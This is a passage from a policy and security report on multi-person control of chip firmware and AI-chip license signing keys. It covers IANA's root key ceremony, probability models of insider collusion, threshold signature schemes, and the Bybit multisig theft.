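The failures at Minot and the NSA were largely failures to follow sound rules. If the airmen at Minot had inspected every missile, the warheads would have stayed in North Dakota. No one is known to have stolen a US nuclear weapon or launched one without authority. It is impossible to say how much the two-person rule helped prevent this, because codes, armed guards and a shortage of people willing to try must also have contributed.

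The defense does not work for the Northern Bank, where two managers opened the vault as the rule required. It works only partly for Punjab National Bank. If investigators are right, two people did enter and approve the messages, and a link to the ledger or an independent checker would have stopped them.

Bunn and Sagan argue that managers are too ready to dismiss the possibility of insiders working together. In a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database, and in 1998 a group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. The other 90 percent or so of the crimes involved no conspiracy, which is encouraging for the two-person rule because it mainly stops lone insiders. But conspiracies would probably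 make up a larger share where no one could succeed alone.

Even when a rule fails because people carried it out poorly, such lapses are too common to treat as accidents. Bunn visited a Russian institute that had two radiation detectors outside its vault of weapons-grade material. Work next door set off the more sensitive one every Thursday, so the staff turned it off that day, and any insider would have known when to attempt a theft. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences to a uranium store in Tennessee. A new alarm system there had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had tired of checking them. A chipmaker whose two-person rule delays urgent fixes at night should expect its engineers to start lending each other their cards. It should choose a rule on the assumption that people will sometimes break it.

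### What a chipmaker can copy

The parts of these rules that hardware or software enforces should carry over well to chip signing. An HSM that needs two cards and a separately approved hash enforces those requirements at night just as it does during an audit. Split backups, separate test equipment and a daily comparison of signatures with approvals need money and some engineering, but not military discipline. Nuclear policy has also moved closer to computer security, and the Department of Defense (2024) now includes unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means" in its standards for protecting weapons.

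Other parts depend on penalties that a company can't impose. The U.S. Navy (2017) warns people who handle cipher keys that they could be prosecuted under the espionage laws for breaking the rules, and the Air Force relieved several commanders after Minot. An engineer who lends a colleague a smart card to meet a deadline risks a reprimand or perhaps their job, and their manager may be glad that the release went out on time. The rule that people must immediately stop a colleague's mistake is also harder to follow if that colleague decides their promotions.

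Bank examiners can ask whether a manager took two weeks off. As far as is publicly known, no US regulator routinely inspects how chipmakers sign firmware. A licensing law could provide for such inspections, make unauthorized signing a crime and require an approver from outside the company.

The inspections should include tests, as Bunn recommends for guard forces. An inspector could submit an unapproved firmware image and see whether the second signer refuses it. The tests would have to be a surprise. At the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee, the security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor's force earned $2.2 million in bonuses.

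## How much protection does each added person give?

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) has quantified the protection it gets from shared control of the internet's master signing key. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use, and a set of signatures called DNSSEC lets a computer check that nobody has altered the answer. The signatures form a chain, and the key at the top belongs to the DNS root, the directory of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. IANA, a branch of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this root key in HSMs at two sites in the United States.

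According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), if 5 percent of the trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a group of insiders who could together misuse the key is below one in a million. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on assumptions that a chipmaker could easily get wrong.

### The root key ceremony

The root key's main job is to sign the keys that Verisign, the company that runs .com, uses to sign the root directory. IANA signs them in key ceremonies, roughly one for each quarter. It scheduled the 63rd for November 12, 2026, to cover the first quarter of 2027, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*.

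To use an HSM, staff have to get through three barriers. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. Two controllers then open the safes that hold the HSM and the smart cards that activate it. The cards are in safe-deposit boxes, and at least three of seven "crypto officers" have to unlock their boxes with metal keys they keep themselves. The process therefore requires at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may hold more than one.

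Restoring the key from a backup takes even more agreement. Five people from a separate group of seven have to combine their shares of the key that encrypts the backup. Once a year, they have to prove they still have their shares.

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes the officers as unpaid volunteers who know the DNS and don't work for ICANN, its IANA affiliate or Verisign. Each site has its own seven officers, and the 14 current officers listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 13 countries. IANA publishes their names, which helps the public trust the process but also makes it easier for a kidnapper to identify them.

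A chipmaker could copy much of this for its firmware key, though its officers would find it harder to check what they were signing. The DNS root key signs one kind of short file on a predictable schedule, and IANA can publish scripts, logs and photographs of every ceremony. A firmware image contains far more for an officer to check, and the chipmaker will want to keep some of it secret.

### Reproducing the one-in-a-million figure

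IANA doesn't show its working, but the sum is short. Suppose each person is dishonest with a probability of 5 percent, regardless of what anyone else is like. The chance that exactly three of the seven officers are dishonest is

35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴ = 0.0036

where 35 is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. Adding the chances of four, five, six and seven brings the total to 0.38 percent.

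The plotters also need the administrator (5 percent) and the witness (5 percent). Each safe has two controllers, and either one can open it, so the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent. Multiplying everything together gives

0.0038 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.00000009

or about 1 in 11 million. Stealing a backup is a still less promising route. It takes five share holders, an administrator, a witness and one controller, and the same method puts the chance of finding them at about 1 in 680 million.

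IANA's claim therefore holds by a wide margin if the 5 percent figure is right, but IANA gives no source for it, and the result is very sensitive to it. The chance of a successful plot is still just below one in a million at 7 percent, but it rises to 1 in 108,000 at 10 percent and 1 in 1,300 at 20 percent. Raising the chance that each person is dishonest from 5 to 20 percent makes a successful plot more than 8,000 times as likely, because the increase applies to every person the plot needs.

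The calculation also assumes that only one person can serve as administrator and only one as witness. IANA doesn't say how many people hold these roles, but each probably has at least one substitute in case someone is sick. If three people can fill each role, the chance is about 1 in 1.4 million. If four can, it rises to 1 in 810,000, which exceeds IANA's limit.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344, so the PIN protects nothing. Staff who broke open three deposit boxes could presumably also activate the HSM without the officers. This would take four staff, and the chance that all four are dishonest is about 1 in 42,000. They would be on video, and the officers would find the damage at the next ceremony, so the break-in would be hard to hide. But discovery three months later may not matter to a smuggler who needs only one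 firmware image.

### Two signers out of how many?

Most companies would rather let any two of ten engineers sign than depend on two named people who may be on vacation. This is convenient, but it weakens protection more than it seems to. If 5 percent of people are dishonest, the chance that two fixed signers are both dishonest is 0.25 percent. The chance that at least two people in a group of ten are dishonest is 8.6 percent, which is 34 times as high. In a group of 20, it is 26 percent.

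Requiring a third signature doesn't necessarily make up for having a large group of eligible signers. If any three of ten people can approve a release, the risk is 1.2 percent, nearly five times the risk with two fixed signers. When a chipmaker says that three people must approve each release, a regulator should ask how many people are eligible to approve it.

A dishonest pair still has to end up at the same signing. If the company picks two of the ten at random each time, and exactly two are corrupt, they will be paired on average once in 45 signings. This is a real obstacle for a plot with a deadline, but a licensing office that signs a batch every week would probably pair them within a year or so, and sooner if staff can swap shifts. The two also have to discover that they are both corrupt, which is risky because an honest colleague they sound out could report them to security.

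### When signers are corrupt for the same reason

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if one person's dishonesty makes another's neither more nor less likely. People who work together share managers, grievances and sometimes a failing employer, so they may well become dishonest together.

Suppose that nine companies in ten are entirely honest, and that in the tenth, half the staff would go along with a fraud. The average rate of dishonesty is still 5 percent, but the chance that two fixed signers from the same company are both dishonest is 2.5 percent, ten times the earlier figure. If one company picked at random from this group supplied everybody for a ceremony like IANA's, the chance of a successful plot would rise from 1 in 11 million to about 1 in 90. These figures are invented, but they show that adding people can give little protection when they all work for the same company.

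IANA's outside officers are a sensible answer to this. Seven volunteers from seven countries are unlikely to be angry at the same boss, but the administrator, witness and controllers all work for ICANN or its affiliate as employees or contractors. If their management wanted an improper signature and all four obeyed, they would add no protection and only the officers could stop it. The chance that three of the seven officers would cooperate is 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 270.

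For a chipmaker, this makes one approver from a regulator or an independent auditor more valuable than several more from the engineering department.

### A briber looking for accomplices

So far, we have assumed that each person is either honest or dishonest from the start. A briber makes people dishonest by offering them bribes, chooses whom to approach, and has to worry about who might reveal the offer.

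Suppose that each person approached accepts with probability *a* and reports the offer with probability *r*. Everyone else refuses and keeps quiet, which costs the briber only time. The next answer that matters is therefore an acceptance with probability *a*/(*a* + *r*), and the chance of gaining *k* accomplices before the first report is

(*a*/(*a* + *r*))ᵏ

If 5 percent of people accept, the briber's chances are as follows. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate among signing staff.

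| Accomplices needed | If 50% report | If 5% report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 12.5% |

Each added signer cuts the briber's chance of success to an eleventh of what it was if half the staff report offers, but only to half if hardly anyone does. A company with one signer is therefore better protected if half its staff report offers (the briber has a 9 percent chance) than a company with three signers where hardly anyone does (12.5 percent). Getting people to report is also probably cheaper than hiring more signers. Staff need to know whom to call and be confident that they won't lose their clearance or job for reporting.

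The formula assumes that the briber never runs out of people to ask, so it overstates the danger in a small team. With ten signers and a 5 percent reporting rate, the chance of finding two accomplices is about 7 percent, rather than the 25 percent the formula gives, because the briber often runs out of signers first. With only two signers, both have to accept, so the chance falls to 0.25 percent whatever the reporting rate. Keeping the group small therefore helps most in companies where staff don't report offers.

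Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It treats each approach as independent of the last, but the first accomplice can tell the briber who is in debt and who would report the approach to security. Muhammad Fahd paid his early recruits at AT&T for this kind of advice. Suppose an accomplice picks out a colleague who has a 30 percent chance of accepting and a 10 percent chance of reporting. The second recruitment then has a 75 percent chance of succeeding. If half the staff would normally report an approach, the chance of recruiting both signers rises from 0.8 percent to 7 percent.

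The model also treats the first report as the end of the bribery attempt, but a briber who writes from an anonymous account loses little from being reported. A report protects the company only if the company acts on it, for instance by warning the other signers and reviewing recent signatures.

### How often insiders find accomplices

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, and 49 percent of them had more than one perpetrator.

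| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

At technology companies, 54 percent of cases had several perpetrators. Going by that figure, a chipmaker could hardly treat collusion as rare. Bunn and Sagan took a much lower figure, about 10 percent, from a database of insider crimes at guarded facilities.

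The survey probably overstates how often insiders collude, though. It asked each examiner about the single largest case they had recently investigated, and frauds with several perpetrators tend to be larger. The accomplices were also often outsiders, with vendors making up 29 percent of them and customers 11 percent, compared with 48 percent for other employees. A clerk who takes kickbacks from a supplier counts as a case with two perpetrators, but requiring a second clerk's approval might have stopped it. The share of cases in which two insiders worked together must be below 49 percent, perhaps well below.

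ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, since a large theft may need more people.

Spies more closely resemble the insiders a foreign government might recruit at a chipmaker. Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002) studied 150 Americans who spied or tried to. It found that 57 percent acted alone, 26 percent worked in pairs and 17 percent belonged to larger groups. These percentages count people, so a ring of seven counts seven times. Going by the names it lists, there were 86 lone spies, 27 pairs and eight groups, so about 29 percent of the 121 operations involved more than one person.

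Even that figure overstates how often spies would have beaten a two-person rule, because some of the partners were spouses or foreign contacts who had no access to secrets themselves. On the other hand, most spies could copy a document without help, and more of them might have looked for an accomplice if they had needed one.

Spies who worked with others tended to last longer than those who worked alone, even though more people could have talked. Among spies who passed information, 39 percent of the loners lasted less than a year, compared with 18 percent of those in pairs and 5 percent of those in groups. Almost half of the group members kept going for five years or more. These figures don't prove that groups are safer for their members, since part of the explanation may be that spies who last longer have more chances to recruit others. But a company shouldn't count on one conspirator to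 give the others away.

The studies also show that friends or relatives recruited 10 of the 15 group members whose recruiter is known, whereas foreign intelligence services recruited 20 of the 22 lone spies who didn't volunteer. Herbig (2017) found in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* that recruitment by friends and family has become more common. It accounted for 7 of 33 recruits among Americans who began spying before 1980, and for 11 of 27 among those who began in 1990 or later.

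So the second accomplice is often someone the first already knows well, as in the 7 percent example rather than the 0.8 percent one. A chipmaker can make sure that close friends, relatives and long-standing teammates can't make up a quorum by themselves. It also shouldn't assume that half its staff would report an offer. Herbig and Wiskoff say that co-workers' reports led to the capture of some spies, but that others carried on because co-workers were reluctant to report them.

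### What a larger quorum costs

If a company required signatures from all seven of its seven signers, the process would in theory be nearly impossible to corrupt, but the company could rarely sign anything. The following table compares several rules, assuming that each signer is available at short notice 80 percent of the time and, as before, that 5 percent of people are dishonest and people act independently.

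| Rule | Chance that enough signers are dishonest | Chance that enough are available | Refusals needed to block signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 64% | 1 |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% | 3 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 99.5% | 5 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 85% | 3 |

Three of five is better than two of two in every column, so a company that can find five suitable people has little reason to rely on a fixed pair. The comparison also makes sense of IANA's choice to require three of seven people for routine ceremonies, which have to happen on time, and five of seven for restoring a backup, which it should almost never need to do.

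The last column matters because signers also have power when they refuse to sign. Under a five-of-seven rule, three people can stop all signing, whether out of principle, for a bribe or because someone has threatened them. If they stopped the signing of operating licenses, honest customers' chips would eventually shut down. The table assumes that people check with the same care no matter how many others are checking, which Sagan would dispute.

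Two disruptions at IANA in 2020 show how such a system handles problems. In February, the lock on a safe at its California site jammed shut shortly before a ceremony, and a locksmith had to drill the safe open. The ceremony took place four days late, but no websites became unreachable because the signatures from the previous ceremony were still valid for weeks.

Then the pandemic stopped the officers from traveling. For the April ceremony, some of them mailed their deposit-box keys to IANA's staff and watched by video. IANA also changed its policy that month to allow extra signatures to be made in advance, and it signed enough to last nine months. This kept the DNS working, but for that ceremony the insiders held the deposit-box keys of the outsiders who were supposed to check them. The officers could still object to what they saw on video, but could no longer prevent it by refusing to turn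 a key.

Under normal conditions, IANA's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. That is enough because IANA knows months ahead what it will have to sign. A licensing office could also prepare next month's licenses early, but it would then have to guard a stock of valid licenses against theft. A chipmaker, however, can't sign a firmware fix before anyone has found the bug. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in data centers, even a four-day delay, like the one a jammed lock caused at IANA, would be harmful.

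Having more people on call while still requiring three signers would be safer than an emergency rule that lets one senior engineer sign alone at night. Under such a rule, anyone planning to bribe or threaten a signer would concentrate on that engineer and wait for an emergency, or invent one. Going from three of five signers to three of seven raises the chance that at least three are dishonest from 0.12 to 0.38 percent, but it cuts the chance of being unable to sign from about 6 percent to 0.5 percent.

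## Should shared control rest on procedure, on hardware or on threshold cryptography?

If a company requires three of its seven signers to approve each release, it needs a way to stop two of them from signing without a third. It can rely on procedure, by locking the equipment in two safes and having people watch each other. It can buy a hardware security module (HSM) that won't sign until enough people have inserted their smart cards. Or it can use a threshold signature, which several computers calculate together, so that the whole key never exists in one place.

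All three methods make it harder to use the key without the required number of people, but they do much less to ensure that the signers are looking at the right file.

### Quorums of smart cards

An HSM quorum depends less on discipline than the procedures of nuclear forces and banks do, but the company's configuration of the device determines what the cards unlock. In many installations, the cards open a session during which the HSM signs whatever the connected server sends. DigiNotar's intruder benefited from that sort of arrangement. Requiring the cards for every signature is safer and is practical for a firmware key used a few times a month, but it is impractical for a license key that signs thousands of files in a batch.

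If one administrator can lower the quorum from three to one, or restore a backup of the key onto another HSM, the cards offer little protection. These operations need their own quorum, preferably of different people. The company also has to trust the staff who sign firmware at the HSM's manufacturer, because a corrupt employee there could in principle produce an update that copies keys out.

### Dividing a key into shares

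HSM cards and key backups often use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person or program that divides the key, called the dealer, picks a random number, say 3. The dealer calculates 7 + 3*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, divides each result by 11 and keeps the remainder. Alice gets 10, Bob gets 2 (the remainder of 13) and Carol gets 5 (the remainder of 16).

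Alice and Bob can find the key by combining their shares, 10 and 2. The change from Alice's share to Bob's is −8, which is the same as +3 modulo 11. The key is one step back from Alice's share, so it is 10 − 3 = 7. Alice learns nothing about the key from her share alone, because for every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one random number would have given her a share of 10. To require three people, the dealer adds a random multiple of *x*².

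The weakness is that somebody has to bring the shares together to use the key, which puts the whole key in one computer's memory. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key and later sign without the other shareholders. This is tolerable for a backup that the company hopes never to use, or if the shares are combined inside an HSM. If they are combined on an ordinary laptop in a signing room, the laptop's administrator could copy the key during the first legitimate signing.

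### Signing without rebuilding the key

The toy RSA key from the start of this subject, with a secret exponent of 7, shows how people can sign without putting a key back together. The signature on a hash of 4 was 4⁷, which leaves 16 when divided by 33. Suppose one signer has the exponent 3 and another has the exponent 4. The first calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 31, and the second calculates 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 25. Anyone can multiply the two results to get 775, which leaves 16, the same signature, even though neither signer ever had the exponent 7.

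FROST lets any *k* of *n* people jointly produce a Schnorr signature, a common type of digital signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the protocol, but it is an informational document, not an official internet standard. Signing takes two rounds of messages, which usually pass through a coordinator, a computer that holds no secrets.

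Alice and Bob can sign with the shares they already have. Secret numbers are still remainders after division by 11, and public numbers are powers of 2 reduced to their remainders after division by 23. The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which reduces to 13.

1. Alice and Bob each pick a random number to use once, called a nonce, say 4 and 6. They keep the nonces secret and send the coordinator commitments to them, 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18. (With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work back from a commitment to the nonce.)
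2. The coordinator sends both of them the file and both commitments. Each multiplies the commitments, 16 × 18 = 288, which leaves 12. They hash that number together with the public key and the file to get a challenge. Suppose it is 5.
3. Each calculates a partial signature, which is the nonce plus the challenge times the key share times a weight. The weights depend on who is taking part, and here they are 2 for Alice and −1 for Bob. Alice gets 4 + 5 × 10 × 2 = 104, which leaves 5. Bob gets 6 − 5 × 2 = −4, which is equivalent to 7.
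4. The coordinator adds the two, 5 + 7 = 12, which leaves 1. The signature is the pair (12, 1).

To check the signature, a chip calculates 2¹ = 2 and compares this with 12 × 13⁵ = 4,455,516, which also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The check is the same as for a signature by one person, and nothing in the signature shows that two people took part. The example leaves out a precaution in FROST, where each signer uses two nonces and combines them in a way that depends on the file and on every signer's commitments. This blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes.

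An attacker who controls the coordinator and all but one of the required signers can't forge a signature. But Connolly and colleagues warn that anyone who uses a nonce twice can give away the key, and that a single participant can block a signing by refusing to take part or by sending invalid data. The coordinator can identify whoever sent invalid data and continue with someone else. The specification also leaves open how the key shares are created. Using a dealer to create them is simplest, but the dealer knows the whole key, so a company worried about insiders should have the signers generate it jointly.

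Threshold keys also suit chips whose public keys are in memory that nobody can rewrite, because the signers can replace their shares without changing the key. If they add 4*x* to the line in the example, the new shares are 3, 10 and 6, and the key is still 7. A share that a former employee kept does not work with the new ones. But former employees who kept enough old shares between them could still rebuild the key.

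### Flaws in threshold software

A chip built to check another type of signature won't accept one made with FROST. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware. Its documentation, from the CHIPS Alliance, provides for a manufacturer's signature using ECDSA, a widely used scheme, and a second signature that should resist quantum computers. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also chooses ECDSA for a licensing mechanism built into the chip's circuits.

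Threshold ECDSA is harder than FROST because its formula multiplies secret numbers, and each signer has only a piece of each number. The signers therefore exchange encrypted values and prove that they formed those values correctly. Programmers have made serious mistakes in the code that checks those proofs.

In August 2023 the security company Fireblocks disclosed BitForge, a set of flaws in the software of more than a dozen cryptocurrency wallet providers. Some programs didn't check the form of a number supplied by another participant, so a dishonest participant could supply a malformed one and, in the worst cases, recover the whole key after 16 signatures. Other programs kept going after a failed signing, so an attacker could learn a little of the key from each of a few hundred failures. The same month, another company, Verichains, published TSSHOCK, three attacks on proofs that programmers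 had encoded ambiguously or shortened to save time. The attacks could give one participant the whole key after as few as one or two signings.

The attacker in each case had to control one participant's software. An outsider could do that with malware, but a dishonest signer already has the computer. With software flawed in this way, one corrupt signer out of seven could have taken the entire key and used it alone, which is worse than anything that person could do with one HSM card. Developers fixed the flaws, and nobody has publicly linked a theft to them. Storing each share in its own HSM and running the threshold software there would make such attacks harder because the signer couldn't alter the program.

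### Sharing keys that resist quantum computers

Dividing a key doesn't protect it if an outsider can calculate it from the public key. This is already possible for short RSA keys. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher had factored an 896-bit one with AI help. A large enough quantum computer could do the same to RSA, ECDSA and Schnorr keys of any practical length. Chips stay in use for years, so their makers have to choose a replacement for these signature schemes early.

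The main option is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in 2024. An ML-DSA signer produces a candidate signature and checks whether it could leak information about the key. If so, the signer discards it and tries again. A single signer can do this privately, but a group has to reject a candidate without anyone seeing it.

*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, gets around this by having each signer test their own part before revealing it. The scheme works for up to six people, can divide an existing key, and produces ordinary ML-DSA signatures. Signers on different continents need less than a second per attempt, and each exchanges at most about a megabyte of data. These figures are for the smallest version of ML-DSA, whereas Caliptra uses the largest. The six-person limit still allows the three-of-five rule that looked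 attractive in the earlier calculations, and Celi and colleagues say most industrial users want only two of two or two of three.

Attacks on TALUS, a rival scheme for groups of any size, show how immature the field is. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, July 2026) found that someone could recover all the key shares by watching the messages during key generation, without corrupting anyone. *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, August 2026) broke a version of the scheme by getting two groups to sign with the same nonce. This attack requires control of the coordinator and of one signer fewer than the quorum.

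A revised version in *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) requires a new key after about 16,000 signatures. A firmware key would probably never reach that limit, but a licensing office that signed a separate file for each of 10,000 chips every month would reach it in the second month. In Petrie's newer design, nobody could then replace the public key, because it is part of the circuit.

The older alternative is a stateful hash-based signature, such as LMS or XMSS. These schemes rely only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand well, and US guidance for national security systems accepts them for firmware. Each key is a collection of many one-time keys, and if a device signs two different files with the same one-time key, an attacker can forge signatures. Restoring an HSM from an old backup is therefore dangerous, because the HSM may lose track of which one-time keys it has used. NIST's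 2020 rules forbade exporting these keys from the HSM for this reason. *Update on SP 800-208* (Moody, 2024) announced a plan to allow export with safeguards, after complaints from industry.

Kelsey, Lucks and Lang (2026), in *Haystack*, share such a key by giving every permitted group of signers its own block of one-time keys. A three-of-five rule has ten possible groups, which is manageable. A ten-of-twenty rule has 184,756, so even a key with about a million one-time keys would allow each group only five signatures. An unusual benefit of the method is that the dealer can choose exactly which groups may sign, so a chipmaker could permit only groups that include a regulator.

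But the Haystack dealer knows the whole key, and setup produces a data file of roughly 0.1 to 10 gigabytes that the coordinator needs for signing. In *Dealing Haystack*, Muñoz, Agudo and colleagues (2026) found that signing performs about as well as in other threshold schemes that resist quantum computers. They also designed a setup that requires less trust in the dealer, though the dealer could still forge signatures, and considered removing the dealer by having the signers run the setup together. A company that used a dealer would want witnesses at the setup and proof that staff had destroyed the computer's memory afterwards, so it would still rely partly on procedure.

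Official guidance is some way off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited proposals in January, and by mid-October teams had previewed 60 systems, including three for ML-DSA. NIST said it would set deadlines for full submissions only after the last previews. ICMC's *Threshold Cryptography* (2026) describes the process as meant to build up reference material, so an approved product for chipmakers is unlikely soon.

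### How Bybit's signers approved a theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept part of its reserves in a wallet that released money only after several people had signed, at least three according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on Safe{Wallet}, a website that another company ran.

In early February 2025, attackers tricked one of Safe's developers into downloading a fake stock-trading project. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that they used the developer's computer to steal temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account, which got them past its login checks. They worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. On February 19 they altered the code of Safe's website. According to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, the new code targeted transactions from Bybit's wallet, so other customers had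 little chance of noticing the change.

Two days later, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. Their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet, and the attackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from it. Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that someone removed the malicious code from the site two minutes after the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*.

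Bybit said that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in on its systems. No signer was corrupt, nobody stole a key, and every signature was valid. Having ten signers instead of three would not have helped if they all read the same web page. The signers had separate hardware devices for signing, but these showed the transaction in a form that was hard to interpret. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, said afterwards that he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his device.

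Separate computers aren't enough either. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, after infecting the computers of at least three of its developers. Each developer saw an ordinary transaction on screen but signed a different one.

Firmware signers are in much the same position as Bybit's signers, and arguably a worse one, because a hash has no amount or destination that a person can read, as a transfer does. But firmware releases are infrequent enough for signers to spend an afternoon checking each one.

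### Checking the file independently

To avoid what happened at Bybit, each signer needs to check what they are signing on equipment that neither the other signers nor the requester controls. For a firmware release, that could work as follows.

1. The signer downloads the image and the record of its approval directly, using their own account, instead of accepting a file or a link from whoever wants it signed.
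2. The signer's own computer, which the signing system's administrators can't access, calculates the hash.
3. The signing device displays the hash it is about to sign on its own screen.
4. The signer compares the two hashes in full and refuses if they differ.

People are bad at comparing all 64 characters of a typical hash. Comparing only the first eight would be quicker but insecure, because eight characters have just 4.3 billion possible values. An insider could keep changing a few unused bytes in a malicious image until its hash began with the right eight, which might take a modern graphics card a few seconds. It would be better for a separate small device to compare the two full hashes and stop the process if they don't match.

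Threshold signing can help signers check what they are signing. With FROST, each signer normally receives the whole file, which their computer can examine, whereas an HSM usually receives only a hash. Connolly and colleagues recommend this check so that signers don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". A company that hashes large images first, as the specification allows, loses this benefit unless it distributes the images separately.

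A matching hash proves only that the signers have the same image as the release system. If an insider changed the image before it reached that system, every signer's hash would still match.

### Where to combine the methods

| Threat | Procedure alone | HSM quorum | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the key | Stops it only while others are watching | Stops it, unless backups or exports are poorly protected | A thief needs *k* shares |
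| One signer is dishonest | Depends on the other person's attention | Stops them from unlocking the key alone | Stops them if the software is sound |
| An HSM administrator is dishonest | Only if someone supervises them | Only if changing the settings also needs a quorum | Stops them if nobody administers *k* shares |
| A compromised computer supplies the wrong file | Only with independent checks | Only with independent checks | Only with independent checks |

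The case for plain procedure is stronger than the table suggests. An auditor can watch a ceremony, read the script and question the people who took part, and no specialist has to review thousands of lines of new cryptographic code. Procedure also works with the HSMs a chipmaker already owns. After BitForge and the attacks on TALUS, a company could reasonably decide that it understands the security of its safes better than that of threshold cryptography.

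Threshold cryptography has the advantage when people are tired or careless. Two employees who routinely lend each other their safe keys can defeat a procedure without meaning any harm, but a three-person threshold still requires three shares. Threshold cryptography also suits signers in different organizations, who don't have to agree on whose building holds the HSM or who administers it. However, the finished signature doesn't identify who took part, so the company needs a separate record of that.

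An HSM quorum seems the better choice for firmware signing now. Every signature should need fresh approval from signers who make their own independent checks, and at least one signer should work outside the company. Threshold signing makes more sense for a license key that several regulators share, and Petrie recommends both HSMs and a quorum of independent parties for such keys. After a witnessed setup, each regulator could keep its share in its own HSM, bought from a different manufacturer than the others.

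Chip designers can also avoid threshold cryptography by having the chip hold two public keys and require a separate signature for each. The CHIPS Alliance describes a version in which the manufacturer vouches for the firmware and the chip's owner authorizes the update. Requiring the owner's signature wouldn't stop a smuggler, who is the owner, but a future chip could require a regulator's signature instead.

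To share control through Caliptra's manufacturer signatures, the chipmaker and a regulator would each need both an ECDSA key and a quantum-resistant key, and the chip would have to check all four signatures. Caliptra already provides for one signature of each type, but giving the ECDSA key to the chipmaker and the quantum-resistant key to the regulator would be a mistake in the long run. The quantum-resistant signature is there in case ECDSA fails. *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026) reports that software bugs can also expose the keys of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme, and that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argues for keeping an older type of signature alongside it. If either scheme failed, whoever held the other key could sign alone.

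## Where should people approve licenses when millions of chips need them?

Several people can study each firmware release, but there are far too many licenses to review each one that way. Suppose five million AI chips each need a new license every month, or 60 million licenses a year. If an official spent one minute on each, which is only enough for a cursory check, the work would take a million hours a year, or about 556 people working 1,800 hours each. A two-person rule would double that to more than 1,100 people.

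If officials approved chips in batches of 10,000 instead, they would make 6,000 decisions a year, or about 24 each working day. Seven officials would be enough to give each batch a two-hour review, and about 13 would be enough if two people had to review each batch for that long. So people should approve customers, batches, limits and exceptions, and machines should sign the licenses.

Real applications would vary more in size than this. A cloud company might own 500,000 chips and a university laboratory 64, so the office would have to decide on many small applications and some very large ones.

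### How Let's Encrypt divides the work

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), already signs on a larger scale. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says it serves 762 million websites and issues ten million certificates on some days. At that rate, it could sign a year's licenses for five million chips in six days. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025), 12 engineers ran the service in early 2025, when it issued more than 6 million certificates a day.

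No employee at Let's Encrypt looks at individual certificates. When someone requests one for a website, Let's Encrypt's computers check from several places on the internet that the applicant controls the address, in case an attacker has hijacked one route. Software then checks the certificate's format and an HSM signs it, usually within seconds. Even Let's Encrypt's own staff can't get a certificate any other way. Symantec's testers, by contrast, had tools that let them skip the approval team.

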